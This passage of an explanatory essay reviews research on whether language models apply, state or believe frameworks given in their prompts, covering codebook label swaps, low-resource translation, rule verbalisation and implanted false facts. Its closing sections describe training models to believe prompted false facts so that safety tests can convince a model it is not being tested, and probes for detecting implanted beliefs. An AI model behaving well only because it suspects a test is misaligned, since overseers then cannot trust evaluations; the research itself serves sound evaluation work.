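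Nor did Mistral-7B need the codebook once it had the examples. It scored 0.778 on BFRS without the codebook and 0.774 with it.

A lookup can match a model's score without working the same way, so Mishra and colleagues also changed the labels on the retrieved examples. When they moved every definition to a different label but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B scored only about 0.02 against the new definitions. When they relabelled the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. Mistral-7B can evidently learn from its prompt to call a riot an assassination, but the definition isn't enough without examples that do the same.

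If a framework comes with worked examples, a correct answer on a case that closely resembles one of them is weak evidence that the model used the definitions.

### A grammar book without its examples

Tanzer and colleagues' benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, gives a model a grammar of Kalamang in its prompt and tests whether it can translate new sentences. Kalamang is spoken in Indonesian Papua and has almost no written texts, so models had almost no opportunity to learn it in training. The results suggested that a model with a long enough context window could learn the language's rules from the book and use them to translate.

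The grammar is about 500 pages long and contains both explanations and over a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations and translations separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash either the whole book, only its translated sentences and words, or only its explanations, and had it translate 100 test sentences in each direction. They scored the results with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

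| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| No information about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |

For translation into English, the explanations added nothing to the examples, even though they make up more than 80% of the book. For translation into Kalamang, the examples alone gave about 85% of the whole book's improvement. When Aycock and colleagues put the example sentences into a consistent format with word-by-word glosses, the score rose to 33.7, or 97% of the whole book's improvement.

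The explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but a plain word list helped more, which suggests that much of the explanations' value came from the Kalamang words in them. In a statistical analysis, Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. They also trained a small translation model on the book's sentences alone. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse than Gemini when translating into English.

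Translation is a slightly unfair test of whether a model can use grammatical rules, because it also requires knowing the words. Aycock and colleagues therefore added two tasks that depend more on grammar. Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled version, and to label the parts of words with their meanings and functions. The book's explanations didn't help here either. The best results came from combining the examples with a long, standardised list of grammatical features, such as word order, but this beat the examples alone by at most about 3 percentage points on the first task and less than 1 point on the second.

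The finding isn't limited to Kalamang, since Aycock and colleagues got similar translation results for Nepali and Guarani. Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, had four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, translate from Southern Quechua into Spanish. Translations of words and parts of words reliably helped, while passages from a grammar textbook made no difference or made the translations worse. According to *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), follow-up experiments by Tanzer and colleagues also pointed to the translated sentences as the source of the benefit.

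All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no published repeat of the Kalamang experiment with a model that reasons at length before it answers. Zimmerman and colleagues' models followed descriptions of invented languages without any examples, so the other results don't show that models can't follow a described grammar. But those descriptions were short and were the focus of the prompt, whereas the Kalamang grammar is a technical work for linguists. A user whose framework is a long theoretical text with a few memorable examples has more reason to worry about the Kalamang result.

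### Is a swapped label an unfair test?

A person who found the definition of a riot under the heading "assassination" would probably think the file was corrupted. Keeping the usual meaning might then be the most sensible response, so low adherence on a swap test could show good judgment about a broken prompt.

The way researchers built the prompts strengthens this objection. Mishra and colleagues moved each entry to a new label without editing it. In Halterman and Keith's version of the codebook, the entry for riots begins "A riot is a violent clash", so under a new label it would apparently read "Label: ASSASSINATION. Definition: A riot is a violent clash". The answer "riot" isn't obviously wrong, since the definition still uses that word for the event.

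A model can also refuse to apply the supplied definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four models false definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. One definition described a "contradiction" as a case in which the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 declined to answer because the definitions conflicted, while the three smaller models answered anyway. GPT-4 would fail a measure of adherence, although most people would want a research assistant to do the same thing.

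He and colleagues also didn't give their swapped codebook to people for comparison. People would presumably slip now and then too if they had to write "aid" for every threat.

Models can set aside a word's usual meaning when the prompt makes clear that they should. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) tested this by telling a model that "letter" means "mouse" and having it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. The probability of the completion that fit the new meaning rose from 0% to 59%, while the probability of the ordinary completion fell from 18% to 2%. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.8% on redefinitions stated in its prompt. When a prompt swaps meanings without saying so, the model has to infer that the odd usage is deliberate, so a low score may reflect a different guess about what the user wants.

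*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) concedes that a request whose label and definition disagree could count as under-specified, so it bases its argument on arbitrary labels, which have no meaning of their own. Swapping the definitions of two such labels creates no conflict in the prompt, and a model that uses the definitions should swap its answers too.

Neutral labels also have a drawback, because a good name is a legitimate part of a codebook. A codebook uses the name "riot" because the word mostly fits, and a human coder without the names would probably make more mistakes too. A small drop in performance with placeholders, like the one He and colleagues found, is therefore not worrying.

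As the objection says, the swap scores exaggerate how often a model would disregard a definition in normal use. An adherence of 12.87% doesn't mean that the BFRS definitions go unused 87% of the time. But we still can't infer from a correct label that the model used the definition. The objection doesn't apply to the elephant test or the nearest-neighbour comparison, since neither requires the model to use a strange name. Real frameworks also give familiar words unfamiliar meanings, as the riot rule does, usually without a warning. The conflict with the ordinary meaning is milder in these cases, but a user would still want the model to follow the definition.

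### Rival definitions from real research

Researchers can avoid artificial swaps by using conflicting definitions that are already in use. Toxic language is a good subject because some datasets count only attacks on people for their race, religion or similar traits, while others count any disruptive behaviour in a game. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, ranging from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on such datasets. They sometimes supplied the dataset's own definition and sometimes another dataset's.

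Narrow definitions from elsewhere made the models flag too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so it did not signal a mismatch.

But the models' existing ideas of toxicity also mattered. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to each dataset's definition. The closer it was, the better the model did on that dataset, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the definition. A model may therefore get some answers right because its existing ideas happen to agree with the framework.

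When a model mislabeled a text after being given only the category's name, adding definitions, examples or automatically tuned instructions corrected the answer only 34.8% of the time. The rate fell to 20.8% for mistakes the model had made with over 90% confidence. There were only two possible labels, so any change of answer would have corrected the mistake, which means the models usually kept their first answer. Some of these mistakes may reflect disputable labels. One definition from another dataset produced slightly higher accuracy (82.6%) than the datasets' own definitions did (82.0%).

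Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They collected 25 published definitions of six disputed concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. They had each model label the same texts under rival definitions of a concept and counted how often its labels changed. Because rewording alone can change a model's answers, they also measured how often labels changed between paraphrases of a single definition.

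For every concept and model, rival definitions changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as paraphrases did. In the clearest cases, a terrorism database's definition of assassination and a Red Cross definition of targeted killing led to different labels for 48% to 64% of the texts, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the definitions affect current models' answers, and it doesn't depend on unnatural prompts.

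It is weaker evidence that the models apply the definitions correctly. Mamaev and colleagues measured whether labels change, and a model could change its label and be wrong both times. Their highest figure was a 61% change, for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the publisher, which the one-sentence test claims don't include. Under five of the six fake-news prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave almost every claim the same label. Much of the 61% therefore comes from switching nearly all the claims from one label to another.

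Rewording ACLED's definition of protest without changing its rules also altered 16.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's labels. Some of those changes were probably random, because the researchers couldn't fix the model's sampling settings. Yet the model correctly answered 48 of 50 questions about what the rules required when the researchers showed it definitions of protest and assassination.

Small and large models may differ considerably. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, with three PhD students who applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. Every model except Mistral-7B agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another. This agreement could come from the ordinary meanings of words, which people and models share, rather than from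 the codebooks. The researchers also rewrote one vague codebook, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students.

Part of that improvement may come from the students, whose labels were more consistent and so easier to match. But Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the students less under the clearer codebook than under the vague one. Most of the evidence from swapped labels comes from models of about this size, so it probably understates how well a frontier model would follow the same definitions.

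## Can a model use what it cannot state, or hold what it cannot use?

Language models can do both, though some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In several experiments, models classified new cases correctly after seeing examples of a rule, but described the rule wrongly. In others, researchers found information inside a model that had little effect on its answers. So there are more ways for recall and extension not to match than the familiar one, in which a model defines a haiku correctly and then writes a bad one.

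### Following a rule without describing it

To test whether a model can use a rule it can't state, researchers have to give it only examples and let it work out the rule. If the rule were in the prompt, the model could copy it.

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested models on simple rules, such as whether a string of five words contains "lizard". Each prompt showed 64 strings labelled True or False. The model then either labelled a new string or described the rule. The researchers also altered strings in ways the examples hadn't shown, for example by misspelling the key word or changing its case, to check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one.

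| Task | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label ordinary new strings | 99% | 100% |
| Label strings with an unfamiliar alteration | 90% | 93% |
| Choose the right description from two | 45% | 100% |
| Write a correct description | 7% | 72% |

For each model, the figures cover only the three rules on which it classified best. GPT-3 followed its three rules about as well as GPT-4 followed its own, but it did no better than chance at recognising descriptions of them.

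Sherburn and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further, until it could apply each of ten rules with over 90% accuracy, and again asked it to describe them. None of its 200 attempts was correct. They also trained it on correct descriptions of nine rules and asked it to describe the tenth, holding out each rule in turn. It still never described seven of the ten correctly, and its accuracy exceeded 15% on only one.

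This limit on what models can report isn't fixed. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to make risky economic choices and could then say that they favoured risk, although no training example had described that preference. Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work by June 2023, and the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests the gap was already closing.

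The gap hasn't closed everywhere. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), models play a text game in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. The prompt contains accounts of earlier fights, and the right weapon or sequence of actions depends on the guardian's class and role. In one task, the guardian's class determines what size of weapon the warrior needs, except that guardians with one role always require a "great" weapon. This has the same structure as a codebook rule with an exception. Another task has two hidden rules about procedure. The guardian's class determines which extra action the warrior must take, and its role determines whether that action comes before or after buying the weapon.

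Zheng and colleagues scored a player's use of the rule by how often and how quickly the player succeeded. Another model separately scored how well the player described the rule. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task and player | Use | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon with exception: Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weapon with exception: GPT-5.4-mini | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Weapon with exception: people | 0.78 | 1.00 |
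| Extra action and its timing: GPT-OSS-120B | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Extra action and its timing: people | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash is the clearest case of a model using what it cannot state, but its score of 0.60 is less impressive than it seems because players can try again after choosing the wrong weapon. Success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.33, on the third 0.11 and on the fourth 0, so a player who tried the four sizes in random order would average about 0.36. Gemini beat that average without ever earning credit for its description, so it was getting something from the accounts, though perhaps not the rule.

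GPT-OSS-120B shows the reverse. It could often state at least part of the rule for the extra action but almost never performed the action. GPT-5.4-mini was also better at naming the right item or procedure in a single reply than at acting on it over several turns, even though the game gave partial credit for late successes. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) had already reported that earlier models were good at proposing rules but struggled to apply them. Supplying the procedure doesn't always help either. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was explicitly told to check whether every number in a sequence is positive by assuming that the statement is true, reading from left to right, and switching to false at the first counterexample. Its accuracy improved on short and moderate sequences but still collapsed on long ones.

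### Right answers without the right rule

A model that labels cases correctly but describes the rule wrongly may have a rule it can't put into words, or it may have no such rule and get its answers another way.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence for the second explanation. The study gave models five examples of a hidden rule for transforming a list of numbers. One such rule replaces each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third, so that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7. For lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 transformed a new list correctly 79% of the time but stated the rule correctly only 44% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68% and 41%.

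Suppose one of the examples turns 3, 3, 7 into 10, 10, 7. A model can find the answer for 3, 4, 7 by adjusting that result, without using a general rule. Li and colleagues tested this by controlling how close the examples were to the new list. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o got 66% of new cases right when the examples were random. Accuracy rose to 84% when every number in every example was within 1 of its counterpart in the new list, and fell to 49% when none was.

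So GPT-4o relied heavily on neighbouring examples, though it still scored 49% on lists with no near neighbours. Its competence was also local. In one setting, when GPT-4o had answered a case correctly, it got more than 90% of the cases immediately around it right, but in another setting it got only about half right across the whole range of possible lists.

Some of the gap between answering and stating may arise because the model doesn't know what a good statement of the rule looks like. When the prompt included five solved examples of the task itself, GPT-4o's success at stating the rule rose from 46% to 63%, while its success on new cases stayed at 76%, so the gap shrank by more than half. Stating a rule is also the stricter test, because a rule that is wrong only for lists containing a zero counts as a failure, even though it gives the right answer in most cases.

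In one task of the weapons game, the guardian's class determines whether its role controls the weapon's size or its colour. Six possible weapons remain, and trying them in random order would score about 0.29. The six models scored between 0.23 and 0.38, and most earned nothing for their descriptions. When Zheng and colleagues varied the number of informative accounts in the prompt, scores on this task followed the chance that a model would succeed by copying a weapon from the accounts, and didn't rise steadily with the evidence for the rule. On four of the other tasks, scores rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then levelled off, as one would expect if the models were inferring it.

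A model could also describe the wrong rule because the examples fit several rules equally well. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) ruled this out by choosing labelled examples that only one rule could explain. The rules combined conditions on attributes that could be low, medium or high. Four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters often predicted labels accurately without recovering the rule. They tended to add irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels. If the true rule were "high temperature and low humidity", a typical mistake might be "medium or high temperature, low humidity and low wind".

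Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict labels and state rules together, which substantially improved its descriptions without making its predictions worse. The improvement carried over to rules that combined their conditions in a way the training hadn't covered, so models can learn to state such rules. But it's unclear whether the training gave them a way to report what they already had or taught them to work out the rule for the first time.

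### What a failed recital shows

People also do things by rules they can't state. Most English speakers say "big red bus" and never "red big bus", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in consulting a rule first. If it did, consulting the rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on forever. He gave the example of a boy who picks up chess by watching others play. If the boy makes the permitted moves and avoids the forbidden ones, he knows how to play, even if he can't recite the rules.

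By that standard, GPT-3 knew how to sort strings by "lizard". But chess is a good example partly because a boy who follows the rules in thousands of varied positions can hardly be copying the nearest game he has seen. Correct answers to a few cases close to a model's examples are weaker evidence that it knows the rule. In the weapons game, people's descriptions also correlated more strongly with their performance (0.85) than the models' did (0.54). Only seven people played, but those who missed the rule generally couldn't play efficiently.

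How to interpret a model's failure to state a framework therefore depends on what the prompt contains. If the user has supplied only worked examples, a wrong description is weak evidence against absorption, because models can often follow a pattern that they describe badly. The description may still be useful as a prediction, which a tester can check on cases where the stated rule and the intended rule give different answers. If the model's answers follow the stated rule, it has inferred the wrong rule, but if they follow the intended rule, probably only the description is wrong.

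If the definitions are in the prompt, a failed recital is much odder, since copying them should be easy. The application may have replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary, or the model may have misunderstood the request. On the illustrative figures used earlier, nine right answers out of ten on discriminating cases still far outweigh a failed recital, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 28,000 if the two results are independent. But the tester should find out why the recital failed, because a model that has lost the text will also lose the exceptions in it.

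### Testing a definition by putting it to work

Research on invented words suggests that using a paraphrase and observing its effect is a better check than judging whether it reads like a fair version of the original, which is what graders usually do.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, new words for ways of answering. This involves training, unlike a framework in a prompt, but very little of the model changes:

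1. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary. It gets an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word when it enters the network.
2. They collect questions with the request "Give me a ___ answer", where the blank is the new word, and pair them with answers that show the intended behaviour, such as flattery or brevity.
3. They adjust only the new embedding until the word makes the model answer in that way. All the other weights stay fixed.
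4. They ask the model what the word means, although no training example has defined it.
5. They replace the word in the request with the model's definition and measure whether the same behaviour follows. They call this last step plug-in evaluation.

To get the fullest definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word, such as what kinds of responses it describes, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into an instruction. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. In the table below, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

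| Intended behaviour | New word | Full definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The full definitions worked nearly as well on average as the words themselves, so Gemma's replies described much of the effect the words had acquired.

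A human grader would have misjudged the odder results. In an early, informal trial, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for "a lack answer" about tiramisu, Gemma gave a recipe of a few words. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. Conversely, "detailed" was a sensible synonym for the word that produced long answers, but putting it in the request made the answers slightly shorter.

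However, a definition can pass the test without being right, because different instructions can earn the same score. The definition for wrong answers scored 127%, which means that it made Gemma's answers worse than the training examples. It was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, or to refuse to engage fully. That would produce wrong answers, but the training examples did answer the questions, only incorrectly. Gemini's role is a further complication, because the replies it read sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini detected how often Gemma was using the word.

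The same check works for a framework in a prompt, and requires no training. A researcher can ask the model to restate the riot rule, then start a new conversation and have the model label new reports with the restatement in place of the codebook's entry. Suppose the restatement is "a riot is a violent clash between groups, not counting fights with the police". Although it reads well, it omits the exception for repeated clashes, so the labels should differ from those made with the original entry on reports where the police and a crowd fought more than once around a single event. The researcher also needs a third set of labels, made with neither version in the prompt. If all three sets agree, these reports can't be used to tell whether the restatement preserved the rule.

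This tests the restatement directly and the model that wrote it only indirectly. If the restatement reproduces the original labels, it has kept the parts of the rule that matter for those reports. But the match doesn't show whether the model was using those parts in the first conversation.

### A map inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. Researchers can also look at a model's representations, which are the numbers it computes for each word of a prompt. They sometimes find a structure from the prompt in those numbers.

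Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, whose title stands for "in-context learning of representations", placed familiar words at random on a grid. Here is an invented one of the same size:

```
apple   bird   sand   math
city    lamp   rope   milk
desk    horn   leaf   coin
wing    tree   ship   glove
```

The prompt contains a random walk over the grid, but not the grid itself. Each word in the walk is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before it: apple, bird, lamp, horn, leaf, rope and so on. To continue the walk correctly, the model has to produce a neighbour of the latest word.

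Park and colleagues averaged the representations of each word over the recent part of the walk and measured how well they matched the grid. Their measure, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

E = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy falls as the representations of neighbours move closer together. It would also fall if all the representations moved to the same point, but they stayed distinct.

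In Llama-3.1-8B, the arrangement of the representations changed quite suddenly once the walk was long enough. Plotted in two dimensions, they formed a recognisable, slightly uneven grid. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at continuing the walk. Park and colleagues calculated how well a model would do by repeating neighbours it had already seen together, and this couldn't explain how accuracy rose.

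They also tested words that already have an order, shuffling the days of the week around a ring so that the walk made neighbours of days that don't follow one another. The two strongest dimensions of the representations still showed the ordinary week, and the third and fourth showed the shuffled ring. Given enough of the walk, the model continued it in the new order, even though the usual order was still more prominent in its representations. Looking only at the strongest pattern would therefore have given the wrong impression of what the model was doing.

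### Using the map for something else

The task of continuing the walk produced the map. Lepori and colleagues, who distinguish deployable representations from inert ones, asked whether models could use the map for anything else. The four open models they tested, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, formed similar maps.

They first changed only where the walk appeared. The models continued it reliably when it was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a reply with the next word. The maps were about equally good in both conditions, and if anything slightly better when the walk was in the user's message.

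In a harder task, the model saw the walk and then six pairs of words that illustrated a rule. The two-step rule pairs each word with the word two squares below it, so on the grid above, apple goes with desk, bird with horn, and lamp with tree. The model then had to complete a new pair, such as one beginning with "sand" (the answer is "leaf"). The walk never puts sand and leaf side by side, so a model can't find the answer by copying a neighbour. Under the one-step rule, a model that picked at random among a word's observed neighbours would be right about a third of the time.

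The open models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid under either rule. Lepori and colleagues treat this as a modest success, which may be generous for the two-step rule. The grid has only eight pairs of words two squares apart, and together they use each of the sixteen words once. If the six examples are all different, they use twelve words and leave four. One of those four is the new pair's first word, so a model that picked one of the other three unused words at random would be right a third of the time.

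To check whether the rule itself was the difficulty, the researchers wrote out each word's coordinates in the prompt so the models didn't have to infer them. Accuracy rose considerably, to over 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid. So the models could learn the rule from the examples, but mostly couldn't apply it to a map they had built themselves. The representations also resembled the grid less during the example pairs, when the models had to use the map, than during the walk. Neither longer walks nor completed examples of the whole task helped.

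Lepori and colleagues also tested four models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Several did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so the rule wasn't what made the task hard for them either.

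The researchers couldn't inspect the Gemini models' representations, so they asked the models to describe the structure behind the walk. Both could usually say that it was a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, which was enough to count as correct. But saying "it's a four-by-four grid" is much easier than knowing that leaf is two squares below sand. Without written reasoning, Pro did consistently worse, while Flash sometimes did substantially better.

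These models date from 2025, and current ones may manage the grids. Even for the models tested, the result is mainly a warning about structure that a prompt leaves implicit. The riot rule is written out in the codebook, so it is closer to the version with coordinates, where the models performed much better. A framework that a user conveys through many cases, without stating the distinctions behind them, is closer to the walk. A model might continue in the same style, and its representations might even reflect those distinctions, but it might still fail the first question that tests them in a different way. Writing the distinctions down takes little effort and could help prevent this.

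## Does applying a framework show that the model accepts it?

Applying a framework correctly doesn't show that a model accepts it, because a model can reason well from premises it would reject if asked about them directly. Better tests are to challenge the framework or to set a task that never mentions it. In experiments with false facts, models that used a fact from their prompt usually attributed it to the prompt or gave it up under pressure, unless researchers had trained them to do otherwise.

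### A candle in a jar

Many eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly release. On this theory, a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar can absorb only so much phlogiston. The modern explanation is that the flame uses up oxygen until too little remains.

A current chat model should be able to give the phlogiston explanation on request. It can also extend the theory to a new case, such as by predicting that the candle will burn longer in a bigger jar, where there is more air to absorb the phlogiston. The same model will say that phlogiston doesn't exist if asked directly.

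The model might be using the theory as a tool, as a historian of chemistry would. It might be going along with a user who seems to believe in phlogiston. Or it might, in principle, treat the theory as true. These attitudes lead to different answers only when the user asks something else:

| What the user does | Using it as a tool | Going along with the user | Treating it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
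| Asks for the phlogiston explanation | Phlogiston | Phlogiston | Phlogiston |
| Gives no opinion and asks what really puts the candle out | Oxygen | Oxygen | Phlogiston |
| Professes belief in phlogiston and asks the same | Oxygen | Phlogiston | Phlogiston |
| Dismisses phlogiston and asks the same | Oxygen | Oxygen | Phlogiston |

A test of application covers only the first row, where every answer is the same. Some frameworks, such as a professional code of ethics, consist of standards instead of claims. Treating such a code as one's own standard, and acting on it without being asked, corresponds to treating a theory as true.

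### Three measures of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed measures of how deeply a model believes a false fact that researchers have supplied. One of their facts is that cakes normally bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They measured three properties:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly? One task is to write code for a smart oven. Another is to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and so on how hot they run.
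- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the fact under challenge? In one test, the prompt warns the model that it has learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argues against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** Do the numbers inside the network look like those for true statements? To find out, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, on ordinary true and false statements and then applied it to the supplied fact.

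They gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. In one condition, they put the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In another, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents that presupposed the fact.

Both methods did well on generality. When the fact was in its prompt, the model used it in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from it, unless the fact was blatantly false. A user who saw only these results would have good reason to think the model had absorbed the fact.

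When challenged, the model given the fact in its prompt often abandoned it. The fine-tuned model mostly stuck to the fact and sometimes tried to persuade its challenger, but its belief was still inconsistent. After fine-tuning on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

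Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model did well on ordinary questions about the claim but poorly when also instructed to scrutinise its reasoning. So ordinary questions can't distinguish pretence from belief, however many a tester asks.

The standard probes couldn't distinguish them either. In most categories, they classified the prompted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. A stricter probe, which the researchers trained on both implanted and ordinary facts, identified most of the false ones. It missed only the most plausible facts that a model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, since the probe may be detecting some quirk of the implanted text.

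Robustness is also an awkward measure of belief because beliefs should change in response to good evidence. A person who sincerely thinks that cakes bake at 450 °F ought to reconsider after seeing a few cookbooks, but a stubborn person who didn't would score higher. Dropping a framework given in a prompt may also be correct. If a user supplies the riot rule and later asks for an answer from common sense, a model that drops the rule is following the request. It fails a test of acceptance, but this isn't evidence that it applied the rule badly.

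### "The provided facts say"

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce a model that would treat any fact in a specially marked part of its prompt like something it already knew. They wanted to use it in safety tests, where a model may behave well because it realises it is being tested. Researchers would like to be able to convince the model that it isn't.

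Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. A response that included "the provided facts say" would fail this test. People who know that Paris is the capital of France don't cite a source each time they use that fact. Citing the prompt suggests that the model is keeping the claim separate from its own knowledge, and it may then behave like someone following instructions in an exercise.

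One of their facts is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The tests of whether a model uses this fact look like this:

- **Downstream task:** write an itinerary for visitors to Canada's capital, allowing for climate, terrain and altitude.
- **Causal implication:** name the highest national capital in North America and the elevation a visitor should expect.
- **Estimate:** say roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

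None of the questions repeats the fact. A second model graded each answer by comparing it with descriptions of the false world and the real one, without being told which was which.

The researchers did most of this work with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after training it on documents about other facts. Before training, it often didn't go along with the false fact, and when it did, it almost always named the source. On simple questions, it acted on the fact without naming the source 9% of the time. After training that covered 10,000 other facts, it did so 86% of the time.

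The trained model also used new facts on the causal questions and estimates nearly as often as models trained on the particular fact, but in downstream tasks it cited the prompt much more often than they did. It was also more likely to cite the prompt for events after its training data ended, about which it had no knowledge of its own. This may apply to newly invented frameworks too, since a model that has not seen a theory in training has good reason to attribute it to the user.

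But attributing an answer to the framework is a failure only if the aim is for the model to believe the framework. When a model applies the riot rule, a careful researcher would want to read "under the BFRS codebook", because ACLED's codebook gives a different answer. An answer with this attribution can apply the framework perfectly. Leaving the attribution out is also weak evidence of acceptance, since a table of labels has no room for it and a user who has just asked for BFRS labels already knows where they come from.

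After similar training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the supplied facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that most of its apparent belief in these facts is just following the marked text.

### Pushing back

Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test puts a fact under direct pressure:

1. The user asks what the model knows about the claim and whether it is accurate.
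2. If the model affirms it, the user asks whether it is sure, since reliable sources contradict it.
3. The user then reports having checked authoritative references, which state the opposite, and tells the model to correct itself.

The model passes only if it asserts the fact at the start and still asserts it at the end. In 320 conversations about 80 facts, the untrained model passed twice (0.6%). The trained model passed 47% of the time, and 55% after further training that penalised any mention of the prompt as the source.

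The untrained model's 0.6% score counts a claim as a failure whether the model rejected it immediately or gave it up later. The model may have rejected many of the claims immediately, because the first question invites it to check the claim. Either way, a prompt alone did little to make this model vouch for a false fact.

In one example, the trained model keeps answering after both rebuttals that Netflix was founded in 1998, and adds that reputable sources confirm it. The correct year is 1997. This counts as success in the experiment, although most people would call it a serious malfunction.

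### Looking for disbelief inside the model

A model could learn to assert a claim while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates the numbers partway through a network into the words they make more likely in its output. They counted how many of the top ten words at each middle layer meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken".

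| Model | After reading a false fact | After reading a true fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The untrained model reacted to a false fact as soon as it had finished reading it. The trained model reacted about the same way to false facts as to true ones, which is some evidence that it wasn't just hiding its disbelief.

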